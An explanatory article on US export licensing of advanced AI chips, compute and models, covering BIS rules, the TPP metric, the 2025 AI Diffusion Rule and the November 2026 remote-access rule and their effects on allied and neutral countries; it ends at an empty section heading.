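# Export licensing of frontier AI and its effects on allied and neutral countries

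## What an AI export licence controls

Export licensing of frontier AI is the system the United States government uses to decide which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips, large amounts of computing power and, since June 2026, some of the most capable AI models. An export licence is the permission a supplier needs before sending a controlled item to a foreign place or person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses these licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules for civilian technology with military uses. China is the main target, but the same rules govern sales to other countries.

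A software company in an allied state (a country with a defence treaty or close security partnership with the United States) might buy a few servers full of Nvidia chips, rent more computing power from a data centre in another country, and send queries over the internet to an American AI model. Washington can stop all three. The chips may need a licence. Under a rule of November 2026, the data centre may need one too, depending on who its other customers are. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq (2026), Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everybody. The software company can lose access without having broken any rule, and it is usually not the one that applies for the licence.

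### How BIS decides

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. These four facts appear together in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

BIS identifies the item by a code on its Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. The EAR sorts destination countries into lettered groups, some by type of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. D:5 contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Below, "restricted countries" means the D:5 countries and Macau. For end users, BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that need a licence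 for goods others may buy without one. For advanced chips, it also considers who owns the buyer, so a Singapore subsidiary whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai counts as Chinese. The end use can trigger a licence requirement by itself, for instance when the seller knows that the goods will go into a supercomputer in a restricted country.

Some sales that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, lets a supplier ship certain chips after telling BIS.

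The supplier is responsible for applying for a licence. An advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) quotes a definition of the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of the item. That person must determine whether a licence is needed and, if so, obtain it. A foreign company that sends the chips on to a second foreign country makes a re-export, and one that hands them to a new user in the same country makes an in-country transfer. Either may need its own licence, so a reseller in São Paulo with no American office may have to apply to the US government.

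Under the EAR, a supplier also "knows" something if it is aware that it is highly probable, and BIS publishes "red flags" that oblige a seller to investigate before shipping. Companies that cannot follow the rules may decline the business. One commenter on the 2022 chip rule warned BIS that firms would "over-comply" and hold back legitimate exports. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, though it did simplify the calculations. When an over-cautious supplier declines a sale, the effect on the foreign buyer is the same as a licence refusal, except that the buyer has no official decision to contest.

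### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

Later AI rules build on two from 2022 and 2023. On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for sending chips above a set performance to China. It also added controls on chip-making equipment, on supplies for Chinese supercomputers and on certain work by Americans in support of these activities. A year later it found that some chips the rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore changed the performance limits. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6 (groups made up largely of US allies and partners), and to any company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. This brought many neutral states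 into the system, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, which buy technology from both sides and are committed to neither. BIS gave the risk of circumvention as its reason, which for most of these countries meant that somebody else might use them to get around the controls.

When an export needs a licence, BIS reviews the application under one of three policies, which affect how likely approval is. Under a presumption of approval, BIS expects to grant the licence unless there is a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless there is a reason to approve. In a case-by-case review, it has no default answer. The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for buyers outside the restricted countries and a presumption of denial for buyers located in those countries or owned by entities based there.

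The default matters even before anyone files. In January 2026 BIS moved one class of chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and it expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are likelier to apply when refusal is not the default. The change, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and it had a curious effect on third countries. Consider one H200 and one Chinese company:

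- From the United States to the company's data centre in Shenzhen: case by case, if the exporter supplies the required certifications.
- From a distributor's warehouse in Singapore to the same data centre: presumption of denial.
- From the United States to a data centre that the company owns in Malaysia: presumption of denial.

On paper, the company is more likely to receive the chip in China than in Malaysia. The certifications probably explain the Singapore result, since an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they leave. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. It must also describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and list remote users from eight named countries, including China and Russia. A hardware licence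 can therefore set conditions on who later uses the chips over a network.

### Total processing performance

BIS needs a number to decide which chips count as advanced. That number is total processing performance (TPP), and the technical notes to entry 3A090 define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

with the result added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation is D = A × B + C, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each of these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the peak speed on a manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length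 puts the different speeds on one scale.

Nvidia's H100, in the version for large servers, reaches about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (Nvidia also advertises double that, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the rules count the ordinary rate.) Its MacTOPS is half of 990, or 495, and so

TPP = 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

The main threshold since the 2023 revision is 4,800. The H100's score is more than three times that, but below the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review of sales to China.

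The data-centre rule of November 2026 offers a rough check on this. Its threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum over all the chips in a group. The Vanguard USA repeats TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. That is 16,000 TPP per chip, and about 95 servers of eight chips each.

TPP measures peak arithmetic, but a chip's usefulness for AI also depends on how fast it can fetch data from memory. The January 2026 policy therefore also limits memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP can also be hard to verify. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) described how a customer could order chips that look harmless at the factory and have another firm package them into a product above the threshold. BIS had told manufacturers to be wary of designs with more than 50 billion transistors, but then concluded that chips with fewer could reach the threshold too.

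### Goods made abroad, and foreigners at home

Many of the world's advanced chips are made outside the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

Suppose a Korean firm designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and the customer is in a D:4 country. No American company takes part in the sale. The EAR still apply if three conditions are all met. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain controlled technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major component (equipment essential to production, including testing equipment) is itself such a product. Second, the chip must fall under 3A090 or a related entry. Third, the seller must know that the chip is going to a country in the groups named in 2023, or to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent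 is in a restricted country. The usual questions about item, destination, user and use then follow.

How much the rule covers depends on how hard it is to make advanced chips without American tools. BIS judged in 2025 that it was extremely challenging to make chips above its thresholds without US technology, software and tools. If that is right, nearly every advanced chip on the market meets the technology condition, and the seller's nationality makes little difference.

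A deemed export happens without the item leaving the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016) counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The definition covers source code, which people read and edit, but not object code, which machines run. So a Californian chip designer who shows controlled files to a colleague with a Canadian passport exports them to Canada, even if the colleague was born in Iran. The Bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains that US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as some refugees, are exempt. Universities and technology firms are typical applicants for deemed export licences. The June 2026 order to Anthropic also covered the company's own foreign employees.

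### Renting computing power

For most of the cloud industry's history, BIS held that selling remote access to a computer was not an export. In January 2009, answering a company's 2008 question about "grid and cloud computing", it said that a provider of computing capacity sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore needed no licence and did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

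Under the opinion, sending controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to the customer was still an export. A provider could not knowingly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work through any form of service, and Treasury sanctions still applied. If BIS had allowed a computer to be exported on condition that nationals of certain countries did not use it, that condition remained in force unless the computer was part of a shared pool and nobody could tell which system a given user was on.

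The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two more opinions on cloud computing. The first, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (January 2011), is listed in the agency's *Advisory Opinions* and concerns a provider's foreign staff. Since the provider does not export what its customers store, it makes no deemed export when a foreign administrator maintains the system. The second, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with programs that customers use on a server without downloading them. BIS again found no export of software, even where the users were foreign governments and the program contained restricted encryption. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was the only one of the main US export agencies to have given formal guidance on the cloud, so the industry had little else to go by.

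Once the chip controls existed, these opinions left a gap. A Chinese company that could not buy H100 chips could rent them in a third country, and ordinarily neither the company nor the data centre needed permission. BIS set out to close the gap in November 2026, but its authority to do so is disputed. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) points out that BIS had itself urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, and that the bill has not become law.

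### What the government wants from licensing

The first aim is to keep military capability from rivals, above all China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the most capable AI models require advanced chips and that such models can help design weapons of mass destruction and run autonomous weapons. Its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) also lists faster military planning, radar, signals intelligence, jamming and the surveillance of citizens as uses of concern. The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs BIS to control items that could serve military programmes threatening the United States or its allies, so the controls are intended to benefit allied governments too.

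The second aim, preventing diversion, is the one that involves third countries. Diversion means passing an item on to a user or country for which BIS did not license it. BIS reported "persistent efforts" to get around the chip controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and through data centres around the world. It called its controls effective but conceded that they had not entirely stopped diversion. The concession is more believable than the claim of effectiveness, because BIS was judging its own work and had an interest in reporting success.

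The third is leverage, which BIS states less openly. The power to refuse a licence lets Washington ask for something in return for approval, such as investment or security commitments. Washington can also use this power to back threats. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or have names added to the Entity List.

BIS has faced the main objection to its controls from the start, when a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the 2022 rule would leave a gap for foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, to fill. BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone and meant to keep the controls as narrow as it could. It also agreed that companies comply better when they have time to prepare, and it delayed the start of most of the 2023 changes by 30 days. It rejected a much longer delay, arguing that six months' notice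 in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile. That is a good reason to act quickly, but part of the burden falls on everyone else who buys American chips, because export rules of this kind can lawfully take effect without prior notice or public comment. The January 2026 policy took effect the day it was published.

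## Licensing by country under the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to every country and limited how much computing power most of them could receive. BIS never enforced the rule, because the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It is still a useful example of a plan for rationing chips among countries that are not rivals of the United States, because BIS specified almost every part of it numerically.

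### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted countries by the risk that chips sent there would be diverted to unauthorised users. Eighteen partners kept nearly free access: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of them could buy any number of chips for use there without a licence once it had signed a one-time certificate. The company had to promise not to pass the chips to firms from outside the group or rent such firms the computing power to train a frontier model. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. Any parent company also had to be based in the group, so the Berlin subsidiary of a Polish firm did not qualify.

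Nothing changed for the restricted countries. All remaining countries fell into a middle group, which included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, along with India, Brazil, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. The rule sorted more than 100 countries into tiers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

### What a middle-group country could buy

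BIS wrote the limits in TPP. The chip counts in this table assume H100s at 15,840 TPP each.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | 26.9 million per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million per country, 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 |
| Ordinary licence, with a government agreement | up to 1.58 billion per country, 2025 to 2027 | about 100,000 |
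| Approved buyer from any unrestricted country | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approved cloud company from the US or a partner country | 7% of the company's computing power in any one middle-group country, 25% in all of them | depends on the company's size |

The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same conversions for the country quota. Every middle-group country had the same quota, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could license as many chips as Malta. The quota covered all three years together. BIS would approve applications by default until a country reached its quota, and refuse them afterwards. The rule had no method for dividing the quota among a country's buyers, so a few early applicants could have used it up. But BIS made it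 hard to reserve a share without buying by requiring a purchase order with each application and generally limiting licences to one year instead of the usual four.

A country could as much as double its quota if its government assured the United States that it would protect the chips. The rule included a list for countries that had given this assurance, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule.

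A large data-centre company could apply to become a "national validated end user", whose chips did not count towards the country's quota. Its own allowance grew by the equivalent of 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter for the rest of that year. At 15,825 TPP per chip, every step is a round number of chips, which suggests that the drafters began with H100s and converted to TPP. By 2027 a single approved company could have owned more than six times the basic quota of the country it was in. BIS set the schedule to stay about 12 months behind the size of cluster it thought developers would need for the most advanced models.

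To be approved, the company had to give BIS a list of its customers and remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese firms from its supply chain. It needed a plan for proving that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. Its server rooms could not have windows. The company's government had to have an arrangement with the United States, and if either side cancelled it, the company could lose its status. Even an approved company needed separate permission to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a closed model (one with unpublished weights) in a middle-group country. A new control on the weights themselves had the same threshold. Running existing models for customers remained legal.

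Cloud companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for a "universal" version of the same status, which let them build in any unrestricted country under a single approval. They could place at most 25% of their total AI computing power, including that of parent and subsidiary firms, in the middle group, and at most 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore place at most 500,000 abroad, of which 250,000 could be in the middle group and 70,000 in any one middle-group country. To use its full 250,000, it would have had to build in at least four of those countries. A company could also put more chips in Israel by building more at home, since that raised the total from which BIS calculated the 7%.

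### Two orders

A university in Warsaw ordering 32 servers with eight H100s each would be buying 256 chips. At 15,840 TPP per chip, that is about 4.1 million TPP, well within the small-order exemption. The university would certify that the order does not take it over 26.9 million TPP for the year, and the exporter would send BIS a copy. Because the shipment is above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 chips), the exporter would also have to notify BIS before sending it, but would not have to wait for an answer. The university could buy about 1,440 more chips that year on the same terms. None of these chips would count towards Poland's quota, because BIS counted only the chips it had licensed.

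The exemption applied only to direct sales from an exporter or re-exporter. If the university had bought the servers through a Polish distributor, the sale would have needed a licence and counted against the quota. The limit applied to each ultimate owner of the machines, so a ministry that bought computers for ten universities and kept ownership would have had one allowance for all ten, or about 170 chips per university.

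A national data centre with 100,000 H100s is a different matter. It needs 1.584 billion TPP. The ordinary quota covers half of that. A government agreement that doubled the quota would bring it to 1.58 billion, some 250 chips short, and would leave nothing for any other licensed buyer in the country until 2028. In practice the project would have had to take one of the other routes:

- A Polish company with approved status would reach an allowance of 1.5825 billion TPP in the last quarter of 2025, which is almost exactly 100,000 chips, and 1.9 billion in the next. It would have to meet the conditions above, and a separate operator would need its own approval.
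- An American cloud company could own the centre if 100,000 chips were no more than 7% of its total. It would need about 1.43 million H100s worldwide.
- A German company could build the same centre in Germany after signing the certificate.

Nothing in this calculation changes if the site is in Israel.

The number of chips a country could buy under its quota also fell as chips improved, because BIS set the quota in total processing performance (TPP). A quota that allowed 50,000 H100s would allow only 25,000 chips with twice the H100's TPP. The limit for companies rose eightfold over the three years while the country quota stayed fixed, so a country that wanted to keep up had to persuade its companies to accept American conditions.

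### Why allies were in the middle group

Poland, Portugal and Switzerland are in country group A:5 and Israel is in A:6, so under the 2023 rule BIS had not required a licence for chips going to local buyers in any of the four. The 2025 rule therefore made their position worse, while Spain's and Norway's hardly changed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the 18 partners by two tests. The government had to have measures in place to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would lead its firms to use advanced AI in the common security interests of the United States and its allies. BIS published the list of countries that passed but did not explain why any other country had failed. Spain was on the list, but Portugal and Poland, which are also members of NATO and the European Union, were not. Portuguese officials could not learn from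 the rule what their country needed to change to join. The only stated way for Portugal to improve its terms was to give Washington assurances, which would raise its quota but not remove it.

The general reasons for a middle group are clearer. BIS held that any export of these chips raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied state with strong export controls. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without a licence requirement, so any country left outside the system could become a place to buy from. A quota would let companies in the middle group develop any model short of the frontier, which BIS thought would give them most of the economic benefit. Approved buyers could get more chips than the quota allowed, which would encourage companies to adopt American security standards.

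The affected countries objected strongly, ABC News reported. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that the rule would have damaged American relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to a second tier. He wanted EU members to be able to buy advanced chips without limit, and called them "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk". The rule exempted ten members but not the other 17, which included Poland and Portugal. Yet goods move freely within the single market, so a server delivered to Munich can go on to Warsaw without a customs check. The Commission saw this free movement as a reason to exempt all 27 members, but BIS could have argued that it made exports to the ten exempt members a security concern.

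### The dispute over quotas

The best argument for the quotas is that some acts cannot be undone. Someone who steals an advanced model's weights can copy them without limit, and a country that has built a very large cluster keeps it whatever its next government is like. BIS wanted the clusters capable of frontier training to be in the lowest-risk places, and wanted time to study each generation of models before the means of making them spread. It could argue that the burden on everyone else was small because the rule put no new restrictions on using American models over the internet, so a researcher in Lisbon, for example, could still query the best of them.

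The case for limiting chip exports is weaker for countries such as Switzerland and Portugal, because BIS did not describe any misuse that it expected from them and the concern is mostly theft and diversion. The quota was poorly suited to preventing diversion. A smuggler needs a buyer who will sign a false certificate, and the small-order exemption would have allowed each such buyer about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. BIS would have seen the paperwork, in advance for shipments of more than about 200 chips, but it would have had to notice that a dozen unrelated companies were working for the same customer. A government or company openly building a frontier-scale cluster would have found the quota hard to evade.

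The second argument is that limits on supply give the United States leverage. A data-centre company in the Gulf or South-East Asia has no particular reason to remove Chinese equipment or let BIS inspect its records if its supply is unlimited, but it does if doing so would get it a large allowance instead of a small one. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports that some industry leaders praised the limits on the spread of the technology to adversaries, while others expected the rule to weaken America's competitive position.

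Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Nvidia and its rival AMD argued that the limits could push some countries to buy AI technology from China. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations a message that they could not necessarily count on the United States for the AI they wanted. All three companies sell chips or cloud services abroad and stood to lose sales, which is a reason to treat their forecast with caution but does not show that it was wrong.

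Critics predicted that countries reaching their quotas would turn to Chinese suppliers, but that would have required China to have enough good chips to spare during the three years the quotas covered. On the day it abandoned the rule, the Commerce Department also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. If foreign buyers took that seriously, the critics' prediction was too simple, because a company in Malaysia with no American chips left to buy would have risked American penalties for buying Chinese ones. But a government in that position would have reason to resent both the quotas and the guidance, and to look for a supplier that neither covered.

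Smith's complaint does not depend on Chinese capacity. Most middle-group countries would probably never have come near 50,000 chips by 2027, so the quota would have changed little for them in practice, but they would still have learned that Washington was willing to set one. BIS also gave no figures for the years after 2027, so anyone financing a data centre meant to run into the 2030s could not know how many replacement chips it could buy.

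### Withdrawal and repeal

The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, and most of its requirements were to apply from 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and it shared the Commission's view that the tiers damaged diplomatic relations. President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, and several countries there were in the middle group. The investment deals that followed replaced a published quota with individually negotiated terms.

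Because the rule was abandoned by press release, the regulation itself remained in force, and companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, in November 2025 to decide whether the press release was itself a "rule". Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that in early 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft replacement that sorted orders by cluster size instead of by country, and then withdrew it. The data-centre rule of November 2026 formally repealed the regulation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates its entry into force to 19 November, 18 months after the press release. The data-centre rule restored the earlier licence requirements,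 which contain no quotas, for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

BIS says in the repeal that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, according to The Vanguard USA. Claims that the quotas drove buyers to China, or kept frontier training in safe places, are therefore forecasts about a policy that did not operate. The announcement could still have had effects, and Smith's remark about the message it sent is a claim of that kind, but it is an executive's judgement rather than a measurement. Those effects would also be hard to identify from sales figures, because the announcement gave buyers reason both to order American chips quickly and to look for other suppliers. Polish companies had four months to order American chips without a licence, so a rise in Polish orders in the spring of 2025 could have come from companies that had already decided to buy their next chips elsewhere.

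## Licensing by customer and owner under the November 2026 rule

Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, whether a buyer needs a licence depends mostly on who owns it and who will use the computing power. A Polish company can again order any number of H100s without a US licence, as long as it does not rent many of them to Chinese firms. A Brazilian company needs a licence for even a single server.

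The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, so companies had to comply at once, though BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for artificial intelligence.

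### Data centres with restricted customers

The main new control requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in group D:5, two more than TechCrunch counted. China accounts for most of the business at stake, but the rule also covers a Cambodian bank renting servers in Singapore.

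The threshold is about 750 H100s, or about 380 chips of twice that performance. Those 750 H100s would fill about 95 eight-chip servers, which draw about 10 kilowatts each, or roughly one megawatt in total. Latiff and Kok, in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*, put the load of Thailand's 42 data centres at 3,400 megawatts, an average of about 81 each. The 750 H100s would therefore use a little over 1% of the power of an average Thai data centre.

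WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies order more than twice as much without a licence. But that allowance was for a buyer's own purchases and was not available to Chinese-owned buyers, while the new threshold applies to computing power that restricted companies may rent.

It is unclear whether operators must add up the computing power they rent to separate customers. Suppose a data centre in Jakarta rents 500 H100s to a Chinese carmaker and another 500 to an unrelated Chinese bank. Each customer has 7.9 million TPP, well under the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists this among the points the text does not settle. An operator that wrongly counts the customers separately could be making unlicensed transfers.

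Splitting one customer's chips between two buildings does not help if the sites are "linked", meaning a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Many cloud services work this way by design. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating computing for restricted customers from the rest.

BIS also counts computing power supplied "for" a restricted company through another party. The preamble gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. A Japanese software firm that runs a translation model for a Chinese retailer could bring the data centre it uses under the rule, if the work took enough chips. The data centre's operator would have to ask the Japanese firm about the firm's customers, and their contract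 may not entitle the operator to an answer.

The licensing obligation continues after delivery. A data centre in Frankfurt might lawfully import 2,000 H100s for German customers without a licence, then sign a Chinese customer for half of them two years later. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator would need a licence even though the chips had not moved. An operator that bought the equipment second-hand would need one too. Foreign assembly does not remove the obligation either. A product made abroad can normally fall outside the EAR if its American content is small enough, but companies cannot use that allowance for covered chips when they know the product will serve a prohibited purpose.

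BIS reviews applications under this control case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) interprets this as openness to granting licences, but notes that the factors BIS will consider are unknown. Operators therefore cannot tell a Chinese customer whether an application is likely to succeed.

### An older control, read more widely

Staying under 12 million TPP may not remove the need for a licence, because the 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips sent anywhere "for" a restricted company still applies. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement covers such companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In the preamble to the November rule, BIS said the requirement also covers a restricted company that buys the chips indirectly or remotely uses more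 than half of a data centre's computing power.

The two controls cover different arrangements. A Chinese company that rents 400 of the 600 H100s in a small centre has only 6.3 million TPP, but it uses two-thirds of the capacity, so the older control applies. If it rents 2,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a larger centre, it uses only a tenth of the capacity but has 31.7 million TPP, so the new control applies.

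BIS says that the older control "is not, and has never been" limited to the companies that receive the chips, and that anyone who has violated it should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable. WilmerHale says the rules on renting were unsettled before November, and operators could point to the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions. An operator in Johor that built a data hall for one Chinese tenant in 2024 must now decide whether to report a violation it may not have committed. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer first.

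### What suppliers must find out

Under the rule, a supplier must collect and keep information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether the centre looks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies from restricted countries. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) finds that BIS appears to look at control as well as ownership when it identifies the ultimate parent. If so, a Singapore start-up whose Chinese investor holds 30% of the shares but appoints most of the directors might count as Chinese.

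Previously, a seller could ship unless it knew of a problem or had a reason to look for one. Now the seller must be able to show what it asked, and the data centre must be able to answer. A large cloud company has staff to do this. A data centre that sells through brokers may not know who uses its machines, and its supplier has good reason to refuse to sell to it.

Suppliers who ship without a licence must also tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a prohibited use needs BIS's permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS can also require a company to get a licence for named items by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without issuing a public rule. Katten advises banks that finance data centres to check customers' ownership before lending and to make breaches of the export rules grounds for default.

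### The 90-day deadline and the recommender exemption

A data centre that was already supplying a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies on 19 November must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027 to continue. If it continues without one, it may face "future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying chips. BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the 12 million threshold. BIS also does not say what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision at the deadline.

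Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems" needs no licence if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. One example is the software that chooses the next video on a social media site. Under this exemption, a Chinese shopping platform could rent 5,000 H100s in Bangkok to suggest products to Thai shoppers. If the platform also used the chips to write product descriptions, it would lose the exemption, which excludes anything that generates new content. The supplier has to report the customer's name, the amount of computing power and the checks it made, but would have difficulty finding out whether the customer uses the chips for other work at night.

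Katten found a contradiction between the regulation's text and its preamble. The exemption has no end date in the text, but the preamble says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The text is binding and normally prevails over the preamble, but BIS wrote both and could enforce the preamble, so few operators will want to rely on the exemption after 90 days.

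### Five countries and the American exemption

Separately, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them inside those countries, whatever their use. This raises the number of countries with such a requirement from about 40 to about 45. BIS says these five countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It decides licence applications case by case and considers each country's export controls and cooperation with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

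The licence requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This exemption covers only the five newly listed countries, so an American company building in Vietnam, which was already on the list, still needs a licence.

Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator and an American cloud company each order 500 servers, with eight H100s each, for a new data centre in Kulai, Johor. Each order is 4,000 chips, or 63.4 million TPP, and ships in March 2027.

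| Step | Malaysian-owned operator | US cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | The supplier applies for a licence and waits | No country licence |
| Evidence about customers | The supplier collects it | The supplier collects it |
| After shipping | The supplier follows the licence's conditions | The supplier reports the sale by 1 April |
| Renting 700 chips to a Chinese firm | 11.1 million TPP, under the threshold | The same |
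| Renting 1,000 chips to a Chinese firm | 15.8 million TPP, licence needed | The same |
| Selling the servers to another Malaysian company | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The Malaysian operator cannot promise its customers a date when the machines will run, and the American company can sign up those customers in the meantime. A German cloud company would be in the same position as the Malaysian one. A Malaysian landlord that supplies the building and electricity to the American company needs no licence for the servers because it does not own them. If an American investor bought the Malaysian operator and became its ultimate parent, the operator's later orders would also be exempt.

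BIS can partly justify the difference because American courts can reach an American company's executives and assets, but may not be able to reach those of a small foreign operator. But the exemption depends on where the parent has its headquarters, not on how well the company screens its customers, so a Singaporean telecoms firm that screens carefully needs a licence while an American start-up that screens carelessly does not. BIS gave American companies no exemption from the data-centre control, so it seems to have recognised that they may also have problematic customers.

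The total number of chips in Malaysia may change less than who owns them. The Diffusion Rule's 7% limit on American cloud companies is gone, so they could install large numbers of chips in Johor. That advantage may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has recently talked about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad, though it is unclear what he will do.

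Brazil is an odd member of the group because the companies that BIS blacklisted on 24 November in the best-known diversion case are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS gives the same general reason for Brazil as for the others, so Brazilian officials have little guidance on what to fix. Meanwhile, a Brazilian hospital or university that wants its own AI server has to wait for a licence, but an American cloud company can install thousands in São Paulo and rent them to it.

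### Israeli chip designers

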